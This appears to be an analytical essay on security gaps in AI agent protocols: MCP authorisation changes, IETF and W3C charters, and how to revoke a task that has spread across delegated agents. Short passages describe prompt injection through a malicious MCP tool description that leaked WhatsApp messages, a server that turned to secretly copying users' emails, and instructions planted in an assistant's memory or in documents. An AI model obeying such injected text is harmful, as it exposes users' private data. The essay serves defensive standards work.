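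In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) moved to Client ID Metadata Documents. A program now identifies itself by a web address, and the authorisation server reads the program's name and return addresses from there. An attacker can publish only at an address he controls, so the authorisation server has an address to check and show to the user. Servers could still fall back on the old method.

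| Version of MCP | Authorisation | How programs register |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | Not applicable |
| March 2025 | Optional | They register themselves |
| November 2025 | Optional | Metadata documents, with self-registration as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Still not compulsory | Metadata documents; self-registration deprecated but working |

The November 2025 version of the MCP specification makes authorisation "OPTIONAL" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A remote server that supports authorisation SHOULD follow MCP's method. A local server SHOULD NOT, and should instead take its credentials from the computer it runs on. A hospital could therefore put an appointment system online with no authorisation and still conform to the specification.

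Single ownership made the writing fast. MCP's first text on authorisation took four months and its replacement took eight more, while the Wi-Fi key, the quickest of the ten earlier protections and protocols, took about two and a half years. But divided responsibility between groups cannot explain why MCP began without authorisation, or why authorisation is still optional. The maintainers owned the whole text and left the decision to implementers.

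The developers of MCP's official registry, a public catalogue of servers, also left source-code scanning and defences against deceptive tool descriptions to later versions. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider.

### The dispute over the launch path

In April 2026 OX Security reported a weakness in how MCP starts servers on a user's computer. The assistant reads a command from its configuration file and passes it to the operating system without checking it, so someone who can change the file can make the computer run a program of their choice. MCP's official software kits contain this behaviour, and software built on them inherits it.

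One proposed fix would have let assistants start only verified servers with published descriptions. Anthropic replied that MCP had no vulnerability here, because its design relies on the configuration being trustworthy, and that assistant developers should supply the safeguards. This position is now part of MCP's security policy.

Anthropic has a reasonable case, because someone who can edit the list of programs that a computer starts can often do damage without MCP. The case is weaker if the configuration comes from somewhere else, such as a downloaded project, or if an agent can edit it. The proposed repair would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published the description, and that disruption grows with each new server.

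SIDR left out route leaks partly because of its charter, whereas MCP's maintainers decided for themselves what belonged in the protocol and what belonged in the products that use it. Both decisions left a known problem outside the specification. But an MCP developer can protect an assistant's users at once by adding a check to it, while a single network could do little about other networks' leaks.

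### What the July 2026 specification changed

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide published in May 2026, concluded that MCP's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model" and compared the protocol with early web protocols. Many servers did not check anyone's identity, and many kept poor records. MCP's tokens work for whoever holds them, and the specification did not define how to renew or cancel them. If a thief took a user's laptop, MCP itself would not require a server to stop accepting the token used by that person's assistant.

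The next version, dated 28 July 2026, tightened authorisation in several ways. One change addresses an attack on an assistant that uses two authorisation servers, in which a dishonest server tries to trick the assistant into handing over a code issued by the hospital's server. The honest server can now label its reply with its identity, and the assistant must check that the label matches the server it expected. However, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says only that authorisation servers SHOULD send the label, so the check does nothing if the hospital's server omits it. Assistants also MUST NOT reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another.

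The same document lists these changes as minor, and its major changes are mostly about scale. MCP used to let a server keep a session, a record of an ongoing conversation with one assistant, so later requests had to reach a machine that held the record. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this as one of the changes developers requested most.

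Removing sessions also removed the session IDs that an attacker could steal. But a server that needs to remember something must now issue its own reference, which the model passes back, and make sure nobody else can use it, so some of the responsibility has again moved to the implementer.

The redesign also lets a server ask for the user's confirmation in the middle of a task without holding a connection open. The database company Supabase runs its MCP service without sessions and had found confirmations hard to support. It can now ask users before a query deletes their data. As with TLS 1.3, companies wanted the change for their own reasons, and it also improved safety.

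MCP has formally deprecated the old registration method. Its new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so servers can rely on the method until at least July 2027.

### Is the internet's history a good guide?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that security is harder to add after a protocol has spread. Adding it can slow processing and disrupt services, and attackers can exploit the need to support older software. Early adopters of the security measures also gain little, and buyers used to the price of an insecure product may refuse to pay more for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had there been no cheaper alternative.

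They expect MCP to meet the same obstacles that slowed the spread of HTTPS, IPv6, DNSSEC and the RPKI, because it too becomes more useful as more people adopt it. They say they have not shown that MCP already has a security deficit, only that the conditions for one exist, and they call for studies to find out.

Their examples, however, are all standards that were adopted slowly. Authorisation in MCP is more like the Wi-Fi key and TLS 1.3, which quickly benefited the companies that adopted them, than like BGPsec. If the hospital adds authorisation to its appointment system, its records are safer immediately, whether or not any other server has it. The registration method is different because replacing it requires changes to both assistants and authorisation servers, and MCP has kept the old method working.

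MCP's maintainers also have more control over deployment than the IETF had over routers. They publish the official software kits, and the four main kits supported the July release on the day it came out. That release broke compatibility with software that depended on sessions. The maintainers accepted this large disruption to make MCP easier to run at scale, which suggests that a wish to avoid disruption cannot fully explain why the launch path stayed as it was three months earlier.

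MCP first deprecated HTTP+SSE, an early method of carrying messages, in March 2025, and the July 2026 release gave it another year. It will have survived for at least 28 months after deprecation. HTTP+SSE was not a security feature, so slow replacement is a general problem for MCP, as it was for the internet.

There may be less time to change agent protocols than there was to change the internet's. MCP reached about 70,000 servers in 15 months, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest treating the internet's difficulties as the minimum to expect for agent protocols. Their evidence does not support going that far, because faster growth makes a protocol harder to change, but central control of the software makes it easier.

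The analogy also fails where nobody has a good protection to add. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description contained instructions that led the assistant to disclose the user's messages. Authorisation would not have helped, since the user had approved both servers. The weakness was in how the model responded to text. A better model might resist the attack without any change to MCP, though a later model might also be easier to fool in some new way.

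Bucknall and colleagues draw three remedies from the history of HTTPS: free automated checks of MCP servers, warnings in the official software development kits when an agent connects to an unverified server, and purchasing rules from governments and large companies. They add that these remedies work only for protections the specification defines, and it does not yet define many important ones.

### Security work inside the foundation

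In early 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation set up seven working groups, several of which deal with parts of security. According to the foundation's *Working Groups*, Security & Privacy covers best practice and testing against attacks, Identity & Trust covers how permissions pass from one agent to another, and Observability & Traceability covers records of what agents did. Agentic Commerce includes the authorisation of payments, and another group deals with risk and regulation.

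These groups make proposals to the Governing Board and the Technical Committee. They do not write MCP or A2A, whose maintainers control the text. MCP also has its own working groups, whose leaders have no authority to approve the specification, according to Model Context Protocol.

Suppose the hospital cancels Ana's login after the theft, while its assistant has a task running with the insurer's agent. The insurer's agent should stop and lose its access to the policy records. Identity & Trust could describe how to pass on the cancellation, A2A would need a message to carry it, MCP would need a rule for refusing the token, and Observability & Traceability would want a record. The people who decided on MCP's authorisation in 2025 could change all of their own specification, but this protection needs text in both MCP and A2A, and A2A joined the foundation only in August 2026.

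The foundation may manage such a feature better than separate standards bodies could, since it hosts both protocols and the same companies sit on its Technical Committee. Its groups are too new to tell whether it will. Some of the work also happens outside the foundation. In January 2026, OASIS Open (2026), another standards body, announced a paper on MCP's security from its Coalition for Secure AI, whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft, both platinum members of the foundation.

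The Agentic AI Foundation now has an early "Sandbox" phase for young projects, meant to reach them before governance becomes, in the foundation's words, "expensive to retrofit".

### The Interoperable Context consortium

On 7 December 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Notion invited other companies to join a new consortium called Interoperable Context (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft Form Consortium to Make AI Agents Interoperable*). It aims to let customers move what an agent has learned, such as instructions, documents and working habits, from one company's agent to another's. The founders promise to extend existing standards and develop new ones together where necessary.

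Microsoft and OpenAI are also platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic, which created MCP, and Google, which created A2A, are not among the consortium's four founders. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达、OpenAI、微软联手组建联盟，打破AI智能体之间的数据壁垒* (2026), the consortium accepts in its open letter that companies may keep users' conversations, memories and personal settings on one platform to protect privacy. The article's description of the letter mentions no work on security.

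If an attacker planted a false instruction in the memory of a hospital's AI assistant, moving that memory to a new supplier would carry the instruction along. Portable context would therefore require the old supplier to record where each item came from, in a form the new supplier could understand.

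## Who owns agent safety at the IETF and the W3C

In 2026, engineers also brought the IETF the task of carrying an agent's context from one company to another. The IETF divides up such work in public, and its charters and minutes show which group took on each part of agent safety and which parts no group has taken.

### From one list of questions to several groups

In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), Cullen Jennings, an engineer at Cisco, listed questions that standards might have to answer: how agents find one another, what context an agent passes on when it asks another for something, how people control permissions once an agent holds their credentials, how agents handle speech, text and images together, and how people stay involved in decisions. He and a colleague, Jonathan Rosenberg, had discussed these questions at an informal meeting in Montreal, with 125 people in the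 room and about as many online.

The questions were soon split among different groups. Discovery went to a new group, DAWN (Discovery of Agents With Names). Context and mixed media went to a proposed group, agentproto (Agent Communication Protocols), and permissions stayed with the existing OAuth group. Human involvement has no group of its own. Agentproto's draft charter covers asking a user to confirm an action, but leaves any OAuth changes this requires to the OAuth group.

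There were so many informal meetings on agents, often held at the same time as regular sessions, that participants could not follow them all. Adrian Farrel, who later became a proposed chair of DAWN, requested a session to bring the efforts together. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) gives its date as 18 March. The request, the IETF's *Coordinating Agent to Agent List of efforts*, describes the session as "explicitly not intended to select between competing proposals". Participants could compare the efforts but had no power to assign neglected tasks.

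| Group | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| agentproto | Sessions between agents, and a framework that connects other groups' work | Session on forming a group, July 2026 |
| DAWN | Finding an agent and learning how to reach it | Working group, charter approved October 2026 |
| DMSC (dynamic multi-agent secured collaboration) | Secure collaboration among several agents | Discussion in July 2026, not meant to form a group |
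| WIMSE | Identity of workloads (running programs), including agents | Working group |
| OAuth | Authorisation | Working group |
| webbotauth (Web Bot Auth) | Proving to a website whose bot is visiting | Working group since October 2025 |
| AUDIT | Records of what agents did | Draft charter on the agenda for November 2026 |

DMSC's organisers planned to adapt mechanisms that other groups define and to look for gaps. According to RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* (2026), they also wanted to explore a formal model of an agent gateway, an intermediary through which agents would work together.

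Agentproto's position is the least settled. DAWN's approved charter lists it among other working groups, which suggests that the IETF's leaders expect it to become one. But that mention does not make Agentproto a working group, and its own charter was still under revision when the July session ended.

### The vote on agentproto

Suresh Krishnan of Cisco requested the July session in *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). The session took place in Vienna on 23 July, and the IETF's attendance list has 368 names. Engineers from Cisco, Huawei, Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile presented the case for the group.

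Their main proposal was a session protocol to keep track of a continuing task as agents exchange messages about it. In one example, a user books a business trip through an agent, then tells it to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. That instruction has to reach the right agent, perhaps through several others, and may have to interrupt a large file transfer. HTTP has no built-in way to do this because it treats each request separately.

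The chairs then asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The results were not binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
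| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, based on this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those with an opinion wanted a group, and three-quarters thought its scope was wrong. The vote does not show whether they found the scope too wide or too narrow. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI model from notes, chat and slides, records people on both sides. Brian Trammell and Stephen Farrell wanted a narrower scope, and several others named subjects missing from the charter. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, warned against treating "is it correct" as "is it complete".

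The last two rows matter for adoption because more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement them. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handled sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP was about to drop sessions, which MCP did five days later. Rosenberg concluded instead that MCP's difficulty in combining sessions with large scale showed the need for a new protocol.

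Both could be right, because they were partly talking about different things. MCP removed a session that tied an assistant to one server's memory, while Agentproto's supporters wanted to track a task across several organisations. Ted Hardie proposed dropping the word "session" and describing the work as passing context across trust boundaries, the points where one organisation's control ends and another's begins. He thought this would show the MCP and A2A communities that the IETF did not mean to replace their protocols.

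### What agentproto would leave to others

The draft charter in the IETF's session slides, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), excludes agent discovery, the standardisation of how agents plan and decide, and "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating. Having the user confirm an action to reduce the harm from a hallucination remains in scope.

Altanai Bisht objected to ruling out behavioural security altogether. She wanted the protocol to carry signals that applications could use to detect misuse, such as a fake call, though she did not expect it to solve deepfakes. The exclusion is weak on this point because protocol engineers, although they cannot repair a model, decide what evidence of its behaviour reaches other parties. Suppose a hospital's assistant follows an instruction hidden in a document and asks the insurer's agent for another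 patient's file. If requests carry the purpose of the original task, the insurer's agent can detect that the file is unrelated to it, whereas without that information the request looks like any other.

The draft charter also leaves identity to WIMSE and authorisation to OAuth. If agentproto needs a change to another group's protocol, it may raise the issue, but the other group decides what to do. In the slides, agentproto finds a gap, presents a requirement to the responsible group, then uses what that group produces. The chairs said of this limit, "we cannot direct it." Sandra Murphy used much the same procedure in 2012, when she took the problem of route leaks from one routing group to another, and the solution came ten years later.

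Kathleen Moriarty asked whether anyone from the OAuth community was present, because people had already found that OAuth did not fit agents well and had proposed alternatives. Dick Hardt, one of the people she mentioned, described a design built around a "mission", a goal that gives context to many separate interactions. Hardie replied that a token showing that a request belongs to a mission differs from a token that authorises an action, and that designers should keep them apart. Someone has to write that distinction down, and it falls partly under agentproto and partly under OAuth.

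### What DAWN leaves out

DAWN went further than agentproto, but its charter narrowed along the way. The session request, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities*, used DAWN's original name and described a governance system for registering entities as "integral" to the work. By August the draft charter, the IESG's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excluded registration, stable identifiers for agents, and ways of finding the servers that would list those agents.

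The approved version, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), limits the group to helping a program find out publicly available facts about an agent, such as its type, how to reach it and which protocol it uses. The settings are a local network, a single organisation, or organisations that already trust one another. The charter excludes:

- identity management for agents, tools and skills
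- judging whether an agent is trustworthy
- catalogues of what agents can do
- searching for agents across the wider internet
- all communication after the initial discovery

The charter promises integrity for the information that DAWN's parties exchange, meaning that nobody altered a listing in transit. If the insurer looks up the hospital's agents, it can be sure it received what the hospital published, but not that the agents are safe to deal with or that the hospital still endorses them. BGPsec has a similar limit, since it can prove the path a route took but not that the route should have taken it.

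These exclusions are deferrals in the sense used for the earlier protocols. Under the charter, DAWN or other groups "may take on these tasks" after a future charter, but no group or date is specified. The August draft set a target of December 2027 for the discovery protocol, so work that waits for DAWN to finish will probably not start before 2028.

### Stopping a task that has already spread

According to the July charter, giving an agent an identity separate from its user's lets someone revoke the agent's access without affecting the user's, which matters a great deal for safety. Pamela Dingle suggested that the charter should cover revocation in more detail. She said that starting a session is easy but revoking one is hard, especially when the agent is no longer available.

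Suppose Ana's assistant asks the insurer's agent to approve a heart operation. The insurer's agent passes the patient's scans to a third agent, run by an outside firm of medical reviewers. The reviewers' agent is halfway through the scans when the hospital learns that a thief has Ana's laptop and cancels the assistant's authority. All the work the assistant started should then stop.

The hospital first has to identify the assistant separately from Ana. If the assistant used her login for everything, the hospital couldn't block it without locking her out too. The draft agentproto charter assigns work on agent identity to the WIMSE working group.

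The hospital then cancels the assistant's token, which falls under OAuth. A service that checks each token with the issuing server will refuse the cancelled one immediately, but a service that checks only the signature will accept it until it expires.

Next, the hospital has to find out who else is working on the task. It knows about the insurer's agent but has never dealt with the reviewers' agent. Agentproto's supporters proposed a tree of sessions that links each delegated piece of work to the piece above it, so the hospital's order to stop could pass to the insurer and then to the reviewers. The draft charter covers ending a session but does not list the tree among the protocol's features.

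The order can also fail to reach every agent. If the assistant had divided its task among three agents, and each of those had used three more, the order would have to reach 12 agents. If each had an independent 95% chance of receiving it, all 12 would receive it only about 54% of the time. An offline agent misses the order and cannot pass it on.

Tokens that expire provide a second safeguard, if the groups agree on how they should work. Suppose tokens last ten minutes, and any agent with a valid token can issue a fresh ten-minute token to the next agent. The assistant's token could have up to ten minutes left when the hospital stops renewing it. Just before it expires, the assistant could issue a new token to the insurer's agent, which could do the same for the reviewers' agent just before its own token expires. The reviewers could keep reading scans for almost half an hour. If a delegated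 token could never outlast the one it came from, all three would expire within ten minutes. That rule works only if the hospital and the insurer both enforce it, so it belongs in a shared specification.

Even then, the insurer's agent has rights that did not come from Ana, such as access to the insurer's policy records, which she has never been able to see. Justin Richer said in July that what people call "attenuation", the narrowing of authority as it passes along a chain, often expands an agent's rights within a limited area. Cancelling Ana's authority therefore does not cancel the rights the insurer added. The insurer has to withdraw those itself, and someone has to ask it to.

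The session protocol could make matters worse if its designers don't consider revocation. Its supporters want sessions to survive network and server failures and agents to recover their context after a crash. A reviewers' agent that crashed before the order arrived might restart, restore its saved context and continue reading the scans. The recovery rules would have to make each agent check that it is still authorized before it resumes.

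Some of the work may also have to be undone. For example, the insurer might already have paid the reviewers, or the hospital's scheduling agent might have booked an operating theatre. A backup slide for the July session has two questions about this for the business trip example: "Was any money paid already? Are refunds required?" Agentproto's draft charter excludes the business logic of individual tools, so each company would handle refunds in its own way.

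| Step | Covered by | Excluded by |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the assistant apart from Ana | WIMSE | DAWN (identity management) |
| Cancel the assistant's token | OAuth | None of the agent charters |
| Find every agent that received part of the task | Agentproto, if it adopts the tree of sessions | DAWN (all communication after discovery) |
| Order each agent to stop | Agentproto, through the end of a session | DAWN (all communication after discovery) |
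| Withdraw rights that the insurer added | OAuth for the tokens; no group for the request to the insurer | None |
| Stop an agent that was offline or has restarted | No group | None |
| Make sure the model obeys the order | No group | Agentproto (agents' behaviour) |
| Refund payments and undo bookings | No group | Agentproto (business logic) |
| Record what each agent did | AUDIT, if it becomes a group | DAWN (all communication after discovery) |
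| Record who was responsible for each agent | No group | DAWN (identity management) |

Some of these gaps are reasonable. A standards body would struggle to write refund rules for every business, and a company can fix its own model without anyone's agreement. The offline agent is a more serious gap because the hospital, the insurer and the reviewers all have to follow the same rule. Also, no charter assigns the problem or excludes it.

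In July, Naveed Ihsanullah noted that the draft charter gives auditing as a reason for separate agent identities, but that sessions end and credentials expire. Months later, an investigator may know which credential opened the scans but have no way to learn which company or person was answerable for the agent. He asked whether agentproto's gap analysis would treat durable ownership as a component that someone must build or assume that another group was responsible for it, and if so, which group. The minutes record no direct answer. Thomas Hardjono had asked a similar question in the chat about legal liability, which he said interested the American Bar Association.

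AUDIT may eventually answer part of this question. The IETF scheduled an hour and a half for AUDIT at its November meeting in San Francisco to discuss the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, use cases and a draft charter. The agenda lists OAuth and agentproto as related work, along with groups on supply-chain records, conversation records and remote attestation (a way for a computer to prove what software it is running). The discussion had already spread across mailing lists. Birkholz's reply in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, a thread labeled for the agent communication list, went to the remote attestation group's list. Engineers who follow several lists may catch what a single group would miss, as they did with route leaks, but they still need a group with authority to write the text.

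### Agents on the web

Agents also visit ordinary websites, where the IETF's work overlaps with the W3C's. Website operators often want to know whose bot is visiting, but current methods, such as lists of approved addresses, are error-prone and hard to manage. The IESG created the webbotauth working group in October 2025 to let bots prove cryptographically which company or product they belong to. It covers search crawlers, web archives, bots that collect AI training data, and agents that act for users on websites.

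Webbotauth excludes interfaces between agents and authentication of the user. Suppose Ana's assistant visits a pharmacy's website to renew a prescription. The pharmacy could confirm which company operates the assistant, but would need another method to learn that it acts for Ana and that the hospital has not cancelled its authority. If the pharmacy also offers an A2A interface for agents, it needs a separate way to identify the assistant there. The group also excludes reputation, so a website that catches a bot misbehaving has no standard way to warn others.

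The group planned to send its main specifications to the IESG by April 2026 and its operational advice by August. Its charter requires it to consider the burden on bots and websites and to address the effect on the web's openness. Stricter identification could make the web less open if only large companies found it easy to comply.

In April 2026, people outside the group proposed a related effort at the W3C, the Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group, which launched two days later. Four days after the launch, Yasskin (2026), a Google engineer, wrote to ask how it overlapped with webbotauth.

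The charter review for a W3C working group would probably have raised that question earlier. A community group can start without such a review, but it cannot issue standards, so any protection this one develops will have to move to another group to become a standard. Meanwhile, the two efforts might identify the same agent in different ways. If the hospital listed its assistant in a registry and also gave it a key for webbotauth, cancelling either the registry entry or the key would leave the other working unless someone connected them.

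The IETF's charters do not require the W3C to take part in this work. The organisers of the March session wanted to summarise agent work at the W3C and elsewhere, but webbotauth's charter lists only IETF groups to consult. The web is where a user is most likely to watch an agent act, and browser makers have more power than anyone to insist on a protection, as they did with HTTPS. Few people are active in both bodies, so relying on individuals to connect them is risky.

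### The case for narrow charters

Most of the people who wanted a smaller scope in July had practical reasons. Trammell asked for the minimum set of features that would make agents' changing connections work, and thought the IETF could do something useful with that. Artur Hecker warned that the work would never finish unless the group separated the protocol from the content of the context it carries. Earlier protocol work supports them, since a narrow charter probably helped the DKIM group finish its first standard quickly.

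Leaving a subject to specialists can also improve safety. Krishnan expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent may do and how agents communicate those limits. If agentproto wrote its own authorisation rules, it would duplicate the work of people with more experience, and could repeat the kind of flaws that researchers found in MCP servers' client registration. Jennings thought some uses of agents might not be possible with reasonable security today. Openly excluding such uses is better than offering weak protection that people trust.

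Some groups whose work appears to overlap are talking to each other. A2A already has an identifier that marks messages as part of the same piece of work, and Trammell suggested that the IETF could define its meaning so that A2A and others could use it. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that one of MCP's developers had proposed a change to agentproto's charter. Sam Betts said the Agentic AI Foundation was working on a common set of terms, which he hoped the IETF would adopt. The groups that disagreed over route leaks were also in contact, but in agentproto's case the protocols' owners joined the discussion before the charter was final.

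The argument is weaker for the steps that no group is responsible for. Excluding identity from DAWN does little harm because WIMSE is working on it, but no group has excluded or been assigned the case of the offline agent, so there is no one to ask about it. Changing a charter later also takes time, and SIDR waited about five years for a new charter that let it work on path security. By the time the charters for agents change, companies may have millions of agents running on rules they invented themselves.

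Agentproto's framework is the only planned document meant to show how the other groups' work fits together and where the gaps are, and it is the part critics most wanted to cut. Farrell thought it might be best for the group to drop it and wait for others to prove that agents can pass authorisation along safely. Arnaud Taddei opposed it, and Trammell would have kept it only as a reference for terminology. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier framework that was arguably never deployed, but added that making an unstated framework explicit can expose what is missing.

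There is a good case against a large standards-track framework, which could take years and end up unused. The gap analysis that agentproto already plans would take less work, and companies would have less reason to fight over it because it is an informational document. It could follow one cancelled task and name the group responsible for each step. The OAuth and WIMSE groups would then know which requests to expect, and the steps without a responsible group would be visible while the charters are still easy to change.
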